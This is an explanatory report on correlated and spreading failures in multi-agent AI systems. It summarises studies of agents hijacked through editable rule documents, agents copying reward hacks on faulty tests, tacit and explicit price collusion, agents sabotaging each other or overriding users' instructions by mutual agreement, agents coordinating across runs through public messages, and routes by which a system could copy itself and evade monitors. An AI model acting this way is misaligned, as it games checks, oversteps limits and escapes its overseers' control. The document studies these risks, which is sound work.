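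For the "blind trust" fault, the researchers told an agent to accept a colleague's work without checking it, then put errors into that work. GPT-5 was stronger than DeepSeek-V3 in normal conditions but did much worse here because it followed the instruction, whereas DeepSeek-V3 often checked the work anyway. In about 94 per cent of GPT-5's failed cases, the judging agent accepted the errors without starting a correction. MetaGPT handled repeated and misdirected messages best, because ordinary software filtered them out before any agent had to judge them.

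Jia and colleagues conclude that loops contain errors better than pipelines do. That is plausible, but the loops and pipelines they tested also did different jobs, and a mistake in a table may be easier to spot than one in a computer program. The comparison between the two models is more reliable, since both ran the same system on the same kind of task. The researchers forced these faults on the agents, so the results don't show how often such faults arise in normal use.

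In the branching model, R for a wrong output is the number of agents that read it multiplied by the chance that each one accepts it and passes it on. If four agents read every output and each lets an error through 20 per cent of the time, R is 0.8. It rises to 1.2 if the agents let through 30 per cent of errors, or if two more equally careful agents read every output. Connecting more agents can therefore undo an improvement in each agent's checking.

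*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live test in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six agents over two weeks around February 2026. Each agent had its own virtual machine and long-term memory and could use email and the chat service Discord. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6.

In one test, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent owned by someone else, to follow rules in a document that the researcher could edit. After the researcher changed the rules, Ash removed people from the chat server and sent another agent an email designed to make that agent shut down. Ash also shared the document with a third agent, Jarvis, without being asked. Shapira and colleagues say this extended the researcher's control to Jarvis, but they don't report that Jarvis acted on the rules. In a later test, a researcher posing as Ash's owner gave it a false accusation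 against an invented man, and Ash emailed the accusation to everyone on its contact list.

The same channels also carried warnings. An agent called Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, while another, Mira, complied. When the two discussed the requests, Doug warned that they looked like manipulation, and Mira agreed to refuse them in future. In a separate test, an agent refused to publish a message designed to make other agents send out their identifiers and spread false information. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of what can go wrong and did not measure how often it does, so nobody can calculate R from these cases.

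Their study also includes a false alarm. The owner of some of the agents saw two of them replying to each other endlessly and shut one down in a panic, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to produce a real loop by telling two agents to answer each other's messages. The conversation lasted at least nine days and, without being asked, the agents began designing a protocol for working together. From outside, the loop that relied on a person's prompts looked much like one that the agents sustained themselves.

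Whether anyone can stop a spreading error depends partly on who controls the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, written by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government in August 2026, distinguishes three settings. A company that runs all the agents can check or cut every link between them. When several companies share a platform, each can act alone only on its own agents and needs common rules for the rest. On the open internet, no authority governs all the agents, and failures can affect whole populations of them. The report also warns that human oversight can be overloaded before people can step in, much as Spain's operators ran out of time to switch on their reactors by hand.

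### A single system that spreads itself

The failures described so far spread because systems depended on or trusted one another. A highly capable AI system might instead spread by running copies of itself on other machines or taking control of other agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* examines failures in which populations of agents replicate or capture shared infrastructure.

To copy itself, a system would need its own weights or continued access to a provider that runs the model. It would also need lasting access to computers powerful enough to run the copies, and a way for the copies to survive after its operator shut down the original. Copies that relied on a provider would stop if the provider cut them off. A model with openly available weights, such as Kimi K2.5, would not depend on a provider or need to steal its weights. Taking control of other agents could be even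 easier, because a system would only need permission to change their instructions, or messages that they would obey.

*Agents of Chaos* provides some evidence from 2026 on both routes, though it did not test self-copying. The agents could run commands on their machines without restriction and rewrite their own instructions, but they needed a lot of human help to set up email accounts and rarely took on work without detailed directions. None of the 16 case studies involved an agent copying itself to another machine.

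The evidence on taking control of agents is more worrying. A person who pretended to be an agent's owner got the agent to delete its memory and instruction files and hand over administrative access. Another agent could in principle have sent the same messages. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes rapid growth since late 2024 in the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone, so the limits of the study's agents, which date from February, are a poor guide to the limits of later ones.

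For a self-copying system, R would be the number of working copies that each copy makes. In an accidental cascade, R depends mostly on how the systems are linked and how much spare capacity they have. But a capable agent could raise its own R by trying the easiest machines first and changing its approach when an attempt failed. Its early rate of spread would then be a poor guide to its later rate.

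A self-spreading AI system should leave different traces from an accidental cascade. A cascade follows dependencies or shifted load, while a self-spreading system follows access, such as shared accounts and permissions, and can reach machines that have no working relationship with each other. Systems caught in a cascade stop working or work badly, but a machine that an AI has taken over may keep doing its normal job while it also runs unfamiliar programs, contacts new addresses and uses more computing power. In Spain's blackout, the physics of the grid and the settings of its equipment determined how quickly one loss followed another, whereas a self-spreading system could wait for days between steps and could finish spreading before anything failed.

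Recovery would also differ. An accidental cascade ends once engineers restore the systems, but if a system had been spreading itself, the same unfamiliar program could reappear on a cleaned machine because a copy had survived elsewhere. These differences would be hard to see if the system deleted its records, or if its copies overloaded the servers by using too much computing power and set off an ordinary cascade. Investigators would then need records from before the first failure, stored where the system could not reach them.

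## Why do systems that never communicate fail in the same way?

A common-cause failure, unlike a cascade or contagion, needs no link between the systems that fail. Nuclear engineers began to model such failures in the 1970s because they undermine the standard practice of installing spare equipment to make a plant safe.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose a plant has four cooling pumps and needs only one. Each pump has a 0.001 chance of failing on any given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail on the same day is 0.001⁴, or 10⁻¹², which is about once in 2.7 billion years.

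In 1975 K. N. Fleming introduced the beta-factor model, which drops the assumption of independence. It divides each pump's failures into those that affect only that pump and a fraction, β, that come from a cause all the pumps share. As Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the model also assumes that a shared cause makes every unit fail. If p is the chance that one pump fails, the chance that all n pumps fail is roughly

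βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With β = 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is about 8 × 10⁻¹³. On average, all four pumps would therefore fail together about once in 55 years. A fifth pump would make the second term about a thousand times smaller but leave the first unchanged, so it would barely reduce the risk, whereas halving β would halve it.

The model is also useful after pumps fail. The chance that two or more pumps fail separately on the same day is about 5.4 × 10⁻⁶, roughly a ninth of the chance that a shared cause stops them all. So if an engineer knows only that at least two pumps are down, a shared cause is about 90 per cent likely. But the model leaves out cascades and coordination, so the engineer can use it only to compare a shared cause with coincidence.

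β is hard to estimate. Engineers use failure records, expert judgement or checklists. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the checklist in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, gives 0.5 to 5 per cent for the logic units that make decisions and 1 to 10 per cent for sensors and for devices such as valves. An older checklist, from 1987, goes up to 30 per cent for the worst designs. Critics find the scores in the IEC checklist somewhat arbitrary. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* that most models of common-cause failure depend on operating data, which new software doesn't have.

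Engineers also separate the root cause of a joint failure from the coupling factor, which is what the units share that exposes them all to that cause. If a technician sets all four pumps wrongly, the root cause is the wrong setting and the coupling factor is the shared technician. Removing either one prevents the joint failure, but the coupling factor is often easier to remove because nobody has to predict what the technician will get wrong.

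### The CrowdStrike update

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a routine configuration update to computers running its Falcon software, and Windows machines around the world began to crash. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines.

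CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a feature the company had added in February. The feature's definition listed 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. This did no harm as long as updates accepted any value for the 21st input, as they did in the company's tests and first four releases. The July update was the first to check for a particular value there, so the program tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the update because it was written as if the program would supply all 21 inputs.

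Each machine crashed because of the software it ran and the update it received, not because another machine had crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), a machine could be affected only if it ran Windows with version 7.11 or later of the company's software, and was online and received the update before CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27. Mac and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows machines that first came online after that, even if every other computer in the building had crashed.

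CrowdStrike had sent the update to its customers without releasing it in stages, so the timing was also a coupling factor. If a small group of machines had received the update first, the same flaw would have caused a small outage. The company has since introduced staged releases and lets customers choose when to install such updates. Many of the crashed machines ran services that other organisations relied on, so the common-cause failure among computers caused further failures at those organisations.

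### What AI systems share

AI agents at different companies can have several coupling factors at once. The table applies them to the twelve utilities in the Ohio example.

| What the agents share | How it could make them fail together | Would changing the agents' model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every instance misreads the same malformed storm warning | Yes, if the new model reads it correctly |
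| Training data | Different models have learned the same wrong rule about ice on power lines | Only if the new model learned from different material |
| Supplier | The company that hosts the models has an outage | Only if another company hosts the new one |
| Retrieved documents | Every agent consults the same out-of-date manual | Probably not |
| Instructions | A consultant has given every utility the same template, with a wrong safety limit in it | Probably not |
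| Monitoring model | The model that checks the agents' actions approves the same bad action everywhere | Not unless the monitor catches the new model's mistakes |

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) makes the same point about groups of agents that check each other's work. Agents built on different models typically still share an instruction template, a source of evidence and some of their training data, so nobody can assume they are independent.

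Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when such agents all give the same wrong answer, an operator will see them confirming one another, just as if the answer were right.

### How often different models make the same mistake

The most extensive measurements come from Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They took the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. This happened 60 per cent of the time in the smaller set of models and 42 per cent in the larger. If models picked wrong answers at random, the figures would be 33 and 13 per cent.

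Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 7 percentage points on the larger set and 2 on the smaller. Pairs of more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when the two came from different companies. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between a Google model and one from the company Writer, yet the two gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. An investigator who relied on suppliers' names would have counted them as independent.

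Good models agree often simply because they are often right, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that allows for this. Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions by chance. The measure, called CAPA, is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

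Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure of similarity is zero for two models that agree no more than chance predicts. Models' mistakes overlapped more in the more accurate groups.

They also had nine models mark other models' answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. A judge from the Qwen family passed 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was clearly more accurate. A monitoring model may therefore be most lenient towards agents that make similar mistakes to its own.

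Work from 2026 finds the same overlap among newer models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged about 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of r, their number of effective votes is

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

The nine judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together the judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that figure above 1 ÷ 0.39, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly found that six leading models were worth 1.9 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as different versions of Google's Gemini did. The errors of a leading model and a weaker open one had a correlation of only 0.07, but adding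 weaker judges didn't always make the majority verdict more accurate.

Correlations between pairs can still understate the risk that every model fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 competition mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2 per cent), compared with the roughly 2 per cent expected from the correlations between pairs. Chen takes the excess as a sign that some problems make every model fail together, which is close to what the beta-factor model assumes. However, 17 problems is a small number, and an error in the official answer key would also make all 67 models appear to fail.

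These results allow a rough estimate of β for AI. *More Agents, More Reliable?* applies the beta factor to agents as the fraction of the strongest agent's failures that have a shared cause. A simple stand-in is the fraction of the questions the best model gets wrong that every other model also gets wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models got 9.5 per cent of questions wrong, and all 15 got 1.6 per cent wrong, so the fraction is about 17 per cent. In Chen's tests of a smaller group of 15 models, it is about 20 per cent on a hard set of questions and 43 per cent on an easier mixture. All three figures are above the IEC range's upper limit of 10 per cent.

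The comparison with pumps suggests that a backup model from another company gives less protection than a backup pump. The comparison is loose, because examiners choose questions for their difficulty and a pump's working conditions are not chosen that way. On Colombian law, the majority vote of the 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

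### Is it the models or the questions?

Separate models can make the same mistakes because some questions are hard and some wrong answers would tempt anyone. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim that models agree "too much" depends on a baseline the analyst has to choose, and finds that the apparent excess can virtually disappear under a different baseline. In Kim and colleagues' baseline, models pick among wrong answers at random, so real models easily exceed it when some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

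*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. Correlations between human forecasters are usually between 0.1 and 0.3, but those figures come from earlier research on other questions. Mistakes in the answer key could also make models appear to share errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a study of rough numerical estimates, where the errors of different small models had a correlation of about 0.6. The check flagged 5.5 per cent of the questions, too few to explain most of the overlap.

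Jo's objection matters little to an operator who wants to know whether a backup will work. If every model mishandles a malformed storm warning, the power goes out whether the fault lies in the models' training or in the warning. The objection matters more to an investigator, because a hard input is itself a common cause. The four utilities that didn't use the shared model, for example, could well have stopped because their own models mishandled the same warning.

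Researchers also disagree about whether uniformity is bad in general. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) conclude that in fields such as hiring and lending, using one algorithm throughout is less of a problem than critics suppose. They may be right about hiring, since job applicants are not obviously better off with twenty different bad algorithms than with one. But in a power grid, twelve utilities failing together cause much more harm than twelve failing on separate days.

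### Voting on the same bad evidence

Companies sometimes require several agents to approve a risky action, such as deleting a database. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) examines what happens when the agents' evidence comes from the same corrupted source. In one example, a monitoring service wrongly reports that nobody is using a database while three queries are running. Three agents that read this report may all approve the deletion for the same wrong reason.

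In votes simulated by He and Yu, two of three reviewers had to approve an action. The table gives the share of unsafe actions that went ahead after the researchers corrupted a source.

| Reviewers | Shared evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Three different models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

When reviewers shared the same evidence, adding more of them made a wrong approval more likely. If each reviewer has a 94 per cent chance of believing the bad report, a majority of three will approve the action 99 per cent of the time, and a majority of seven 99.96 per cent. A majority vote is more reliable than its individual members only when each is more likely to be right than wrong. With separate sources, the reviewers disagreed in about 91 per cent of cases instead of 26 per cent, which would have warned an operator of a problem.

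The simulation contained no language models. He and Yu programmed each reviewer to accept bad evidence with a set probability and left shared flaws in the models out of this comparison. The simulation was therefore bound to show that changing the model makes no difference, though it does establish the arithmetic. He and Yu have published 120 tasks for testing real models but report no results from them.

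In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) used real models as traders in a simulated stock market. Each market contained copies of one model, mixed in varying proportions with traders that bought and sold at random. The models brought a share's price closer to its true value when they received accurate information about that value, with or without vague and mixed commentary. The researchers then gave every model eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value rose to five to seven times the baseline.

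The models didn't need to exchange messages for this to happen, although they could all see the price that their trades were moving. The comments also told them to trade on the lower value, so the experiment tested obedience to bad instructions as well as belief in bad information. In a separate test of seven models, Ross and colleagues found that more capable models traded more alike in ways that the share's true value did not explain. Having the same provider made no significant difference, though seven models give only 21 pairs to compare.

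### When many instances meet the same trigger

Up to this point the systems have only stopped or made mistakes. Investigators would have a harder case if thousands of instances changed their conduct within the same hour and began, for example, to ignore their operators' instructions or hide their work. People would suspect a plot. But the instances might have done this without any contact, if each had met the same trigger. The argument that this could happen has five premises:

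1. Many instances have the same disposition to behave differently under some condition.
2. Tests did not reveal the disposition, because the condition did not arise in them.
3. The condition reaches many instances at about the same time.
4. Enough instances respond to it in the same way, despite their different tasks and instructions.
5. Nobody stops them before the change has wide effects.

Instances of one model satisfy the first premise almost by definition, because they have the same weights and so the same dispositions. A model might have no tendency to defy its operators in any situation it has met so far and still defy them in an entirely new one, so the shared disposition doesn't have to be a secret plan. The studies of shared mistakes can't show whether any particular model has such a disposition, because getting the same sums wrong is different from disobeying.

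The premise about testing is plausible. CrowdStrike's flaw went undetected through the company's tests and four releases because none of these used the 21st input. The defect behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026 went unnoticed for months until the load was heavy enough to trigger it. Both companies knew what their software was for and could test it on as many machines as they liked. AI agents are harder to test because testers have to guess which future events might matter, and agents in use may run for much longer than they did in any test.

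How close together in time the instances act depends on the trigger. A corrupted weather feed reaches every subscriber within minutes. News of a war or a new law reaches an agent only when it searches for news or a user mentions it. Agents would therefore change at different times over hours or days, and those that never saw the news would not change at all. Some possible triggers are not shared events. For example, an agent might come to a new view of its instructions after working on a problem for a very long time. Instances that started at different times would change at different times, unless the change spread by contagion, with one instance telling the others.

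The argument doesn't need every instance to respond in the same way. Its fourth premise looks like the weakest, since instances have different instructions, and even identical instructions can produce different answers. In the market experiment, between 42 and 68 per cent of orders, depending on the model, still went in the right direction despite the misleading comments. But suppose 100,000 instances read the same news and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of changing its behaviour. About 1,000 will do so, almost certainly between 900 and 1,100. A tester who had thought of the right trigger and tried it on 50 instances would have had a 60 per cent chance of seeing nothing unusual.

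This differs from the beta-factor model, in which a shared cause makes every unit fail. It is closer to the binomial failure rate model, proposed by W. E. Vesely in 1977, in which each unit has some probability of failing in each shock. In the study of small models' estimates, for example, repeated answers from one model had nearly the same error on a given question, but once the researchers subtracted the average error for that question, the remaining errors had a correlation close to zero. The question shifted all the answers in the same direction without any answer influencing another.

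The chance of stopping the instances in time depends largely on who or what monitors them. A monitor built on the same model may have encountered the same trigger, or may classify the new behaviour as acceptable for the same reasons the agents do. Human staff and simple automatic limits, such as an hourly cap on how much power an agent can switch off, don't have this weakness.

The argument is strong for mistakes. Common flaws, untested conditions and simultaneous exposure have all occurred in ordinary software, and measurements of AI models give no reason to expect them to differ. The argument is weaker for deliberate disobedience, where it depends mostly on the first premise, which has the least evidence. Even so, an official who sees thousands of agents disobey at once can't infer from the number alone that they agreed to do it.

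Such an event would look like a plot in almost every respect. Agents belonging to different companies would act in the same way at about the same time. If asked why, they might give their reasons in nearly the same words, because they run on the same model. Cutting the links between them would have no effect. Investigators who found no messages might conclude that the agents had hidden them, even though none had been sent.

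Systems that fail together because of a shared cause are not responding to one another. When it starts to rain, people all over a city open their umbrellas within a minute, and each would have done so on an empty street. Plotters each act partly because they expect the others to act too. If an AI instance reads the news, works out that thousands of copies are reading it too, and changes its behaviour because it expects them to do the same, it is tacitly coordinating with them, although its actions and their timing might look no different from those of an instance reacting only to the news.

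## Can separate AI systems come to act together without being told to?

Nobody told the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 incident to work together. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents can also end up acting together without communicating, by copying or adjusting to what other agents do.

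### Imitation

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on how cheating spreads, with 20,111 agents from six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Agents were told not to tailor their programs to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing a program that gave the wrong answer for that one input.

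Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared record of the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round. The record marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

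A third of team members cheated in the opening round, when the record was still empty and they had no earlier cheating to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Of 68 agents working alone with that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and instructions without it. The cheating therefore began as a common-cause failure, and imitation then made it almost universal.

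Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment an AI reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw them, 59 cheated too. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as permission, while the code gives agents a method they can use even without permission.

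The habit also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70 per cent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the second problem's record was empty. Of the agents whose first record had also been empty, 32 per cent cheated on the second problem. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent respectively, so replacing the agent removed most of the effect.

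Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. On one of the two problems used, the share of cheats rose from 11 to 30 per cent over four rounds.

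Not all of that cheating was imitation. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, too few to account for 11 per cent of a network in one round, and some agents cheated before any neighbour had. In a follow-up experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty. On the other problem, no agent imitated the planted cheater in 3,055 submissions. An investigator who saw only the map of cheats spreading across the first networks would probably overestimate how much the agents had influenced each other.

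Models also differed. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17 to 58 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a company's name is a poor guide to how its next model will behave.

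All these tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Google DeepMind saw a cheat spread without planting one. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, reports that the company set 100 agents to work on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to exploit the scoring system, and the exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through direct messages. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure. Others objected, but nobody was actively monitoring the agents' tool for reporting grievances.

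### Why some ideas spread and others don't

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of ideas between agents was much easier to limit. They studied ideas that lead an agent to adopt them and pass them on, ranging from a love of whales to the belief that AI should dominate people. In one setting, six agents shared a programming project. In the other, agents met in pairs, and each lost its memory of the conversation afterwards and kept only its files.

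Some of the ideas survived ten such meetings, but harmful ones spread less well than harmless ones. In the programming project, the belief in AI dominance took hold among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among those running on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. Agents with a job to do often forgot to pass an idea on. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions stopped nearly all transmission, and some of the warned agents persuaded the agent that had approached them to delete the idea from its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found several attempts to spread ideas this way on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but no evidence that these attempts were very successful.

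Vaid's warnings were less reliable. A message from an honest teammate brought cheating down to 20 per cent when the record had no labels, but 82 per cent of agents still cheated after reading the same message when the record marked the cheat as accepted. Repeating the warning helped in the unlabelled case, where one warning cut the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12 and a second cut it to 2.

The two studies' results probably differ because of what an agent gains by copying. The ideas in *Mind Viruses* distracted agents from their work, whereas the cheat solved the problem an agent was stuck on, and the system seemed to approve of it. Anderson makes a similar point about the OpenAI agents in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. They were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so its messages may have justified what they were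 inclined to do anyway.

A warning also works only if the agent can recognise what it has been warned about. *Thought Virus* describes a bias that researchers planted in one agent using text with no apparent connection to the bias. It reached all six agents in the network, though it weakened as it spread.

### Focal points and prices

Agents can coordinate without copying or messages if each can predict what the others will do. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a choice that stands out to everyone and that everyone expects to stand out to the others.

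Copies of one AI model should find focal points easily, because they tend to make the same choices even when they aren't trying to match. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started work on a game at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their code branch the same name. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Each agent would presumably have chosen the same name if it had been working alone, so these matches had a common cause and were not tacit coordination.

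Similar choices can also prevent agents from coordinating. When Anthropic had agents share a computer system with limited capacity, each tried to get its own jobs through by repeating its requests up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

Pricing is the best-studied case of tacit coordination. Suppose two shops each pay $10 for a product and customers will pay up to $20. All 100 daily customers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. At $20, each shop earns $500 a day. If one drops its price to $19.99, it wins every customer and earns $999 that day. But if its rival cuts its price to $10 the next morning and keeps it there, the first shop can earn nothing more. By the end of the second day, it has earned $999 instead of the $1,000 it would have earned by staying at $20.

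With more shops, undercutting is more tempting. Eight shops at $20 would earn $125 each, so one day of undercutting would bring in as much as eight days of holding the price. If there are n shops, and each values a dollar earned tomorrow at δ dollars today, keeping the high price pays when

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The threshold is 0.5 for two shops and 0.875 for eight. Software makes the threshold easier to reach, because when a program checks its rivals' prices every minute, a rival that undercuts it gains for only one minute instead of a day.

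A pricing program doesn't need to know this theory. By trying different prices and recording the profits that follow, it can learn that cutting its price soon leads to lower profits. Calvano and colleagues showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), using simple programs that learned by trial and error. The programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the others punished it with cuts of their own and then gradually returned to the higher price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues found that agents running on language models also came to charge more than the competitive price, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more.

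In a more recent experiment by Anthropic, three to eight agents sold goods that cost each of them 10, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they used a public board of listings to match one another's prices to the penny.

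Anthropic calls both results collusion. The agents that talked clearly colluded, since they agreed on a price floor in writing. For the silent agents, equal prices alone are weak evidence, because sellers with equal costs would also charge equal prices under perfect competition, at just over 10. Judging whether they colluded requires knowing how far above 10 their prices were, which Anthropic doesn't report, and whether the others would have retaliated against an agent that cut its price.

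### Truces and offers of help

Agents can also start exchanging messages and making agreements that nobody asked for. Anthropic asked three instances of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them and began to sabotage each other's work. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended with one agent locking out the others or never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce.

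Many of these truces were what an employer would want. The agents removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 runs, they settled the conflict themselves with a contest to see which version ran best. In one run, the agent working in the programming language Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Two of the three agents lost and accepted the result, putting the agreement among agents ahead of their own users' instructions.

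More capable models were not consistently more peaceful. In some runs with Mythos-class models, the agents reached a truce only after one had shut out the others. When agents had to build a game together, those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mainly by each keeping to its own files. Sonnet 5 was the only model tested whose agents shared a lot of code and still got most of it into the finished program.

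The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found agents making contact on the public internet. Its *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. AISI counted 19 actions by agents against real people or organisations outside the exercise, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, although it accounted for only 43 of the 122 runs.

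According to Anderson, Mythos 5 instances coordinated across separate runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them.

AISI does not describe the agents negotiating or dividing up the work, so the case is weaker than that of the OpenAI agents. One agent made an offer, and others picked up what it had left. AISI had given them all the same challenge, so an agent could guess that others would want help with it. The messages stayed where the first agent had put them, so the agents didn't need to run at the same time, and shutting down one instance would not have removed its influence on the next.

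### Training as a subagent

Developers increasingly train models to work in teams. An agent called the orchestrator divides up a task and hands parts to subagents, which report back. If the team succeeds, training reinforces what the subagents did, which usually includes doing what another agent asked. A model trained this way may learn a broader habit than its developers intended and treat any message from another agent as a legitimate assignment. This causes no trouble as long as every message comes from the orchestrator, but it becomes dangerous when an agent with no authority over the model sends one.

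OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports rare cases during training in which agents collaborated through unapproved channels, although they had no tools for teamwork. OpenAI believes they were generalising from training in which agents were allowed to communicate. Contact often began when one agent left itself a note in an outside system and another agent found it. Serious cases became more common as one training run progressed. OpenAI also found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals they received from other agents.

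The rise during training fits the explanation, but it would also fit a model that had become better at finding channels and had learned that help was useful. Anderson considers the second possibility more worrying. A company can change how it trains subagents, but a strategy that agents discover because it works may return under many kinds of training. Anthropic's agents also coordinated without permission. Anderson thinks Anthropic probably uses similar subagent training, but says confirmation would help settle the matter.

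The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without subagent work and compare the results. Anthropic has done something similar for a different behaviour. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude models lied and formed illegal cartels. Anthropic blamed training meant to prepare them for business and for hostile agents. Anderson reports that the behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8.

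OpenAI is building training exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If this training goes too far, agents may assume the worst of one another and behave like the three that sabotaged each other's programs. Anderson also warns that agents trained to resist outside influence may resist changes to their goals and become harder for people to correct.

### Would many different AIs collude?

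In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), the researcher Eric Drexler argued that several highly capable AI systems would not inevitably join forces against people, contrary to a common assumption. He considers collusion among many systems fragile because the participants have to find a common aim, communicate or predict each other well, and trust that none of them will defect. Developers can make each of these harder by using systems with different designs, training and goals, limiting what they remember and share, and rewarding some of them for exposing the others.

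Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, had taken the opposite view a few months earlier in *AGI Ruin*. He argued that sufficiently intelligent systems could coordinate by reasoning about each other's code, and would then act as a single agent even if people tried to play them off against one another. His argument applies to systems that can predict each other very accurately, which the agents that flooded a shared computer with 2.4 million requests could not come close to doing.

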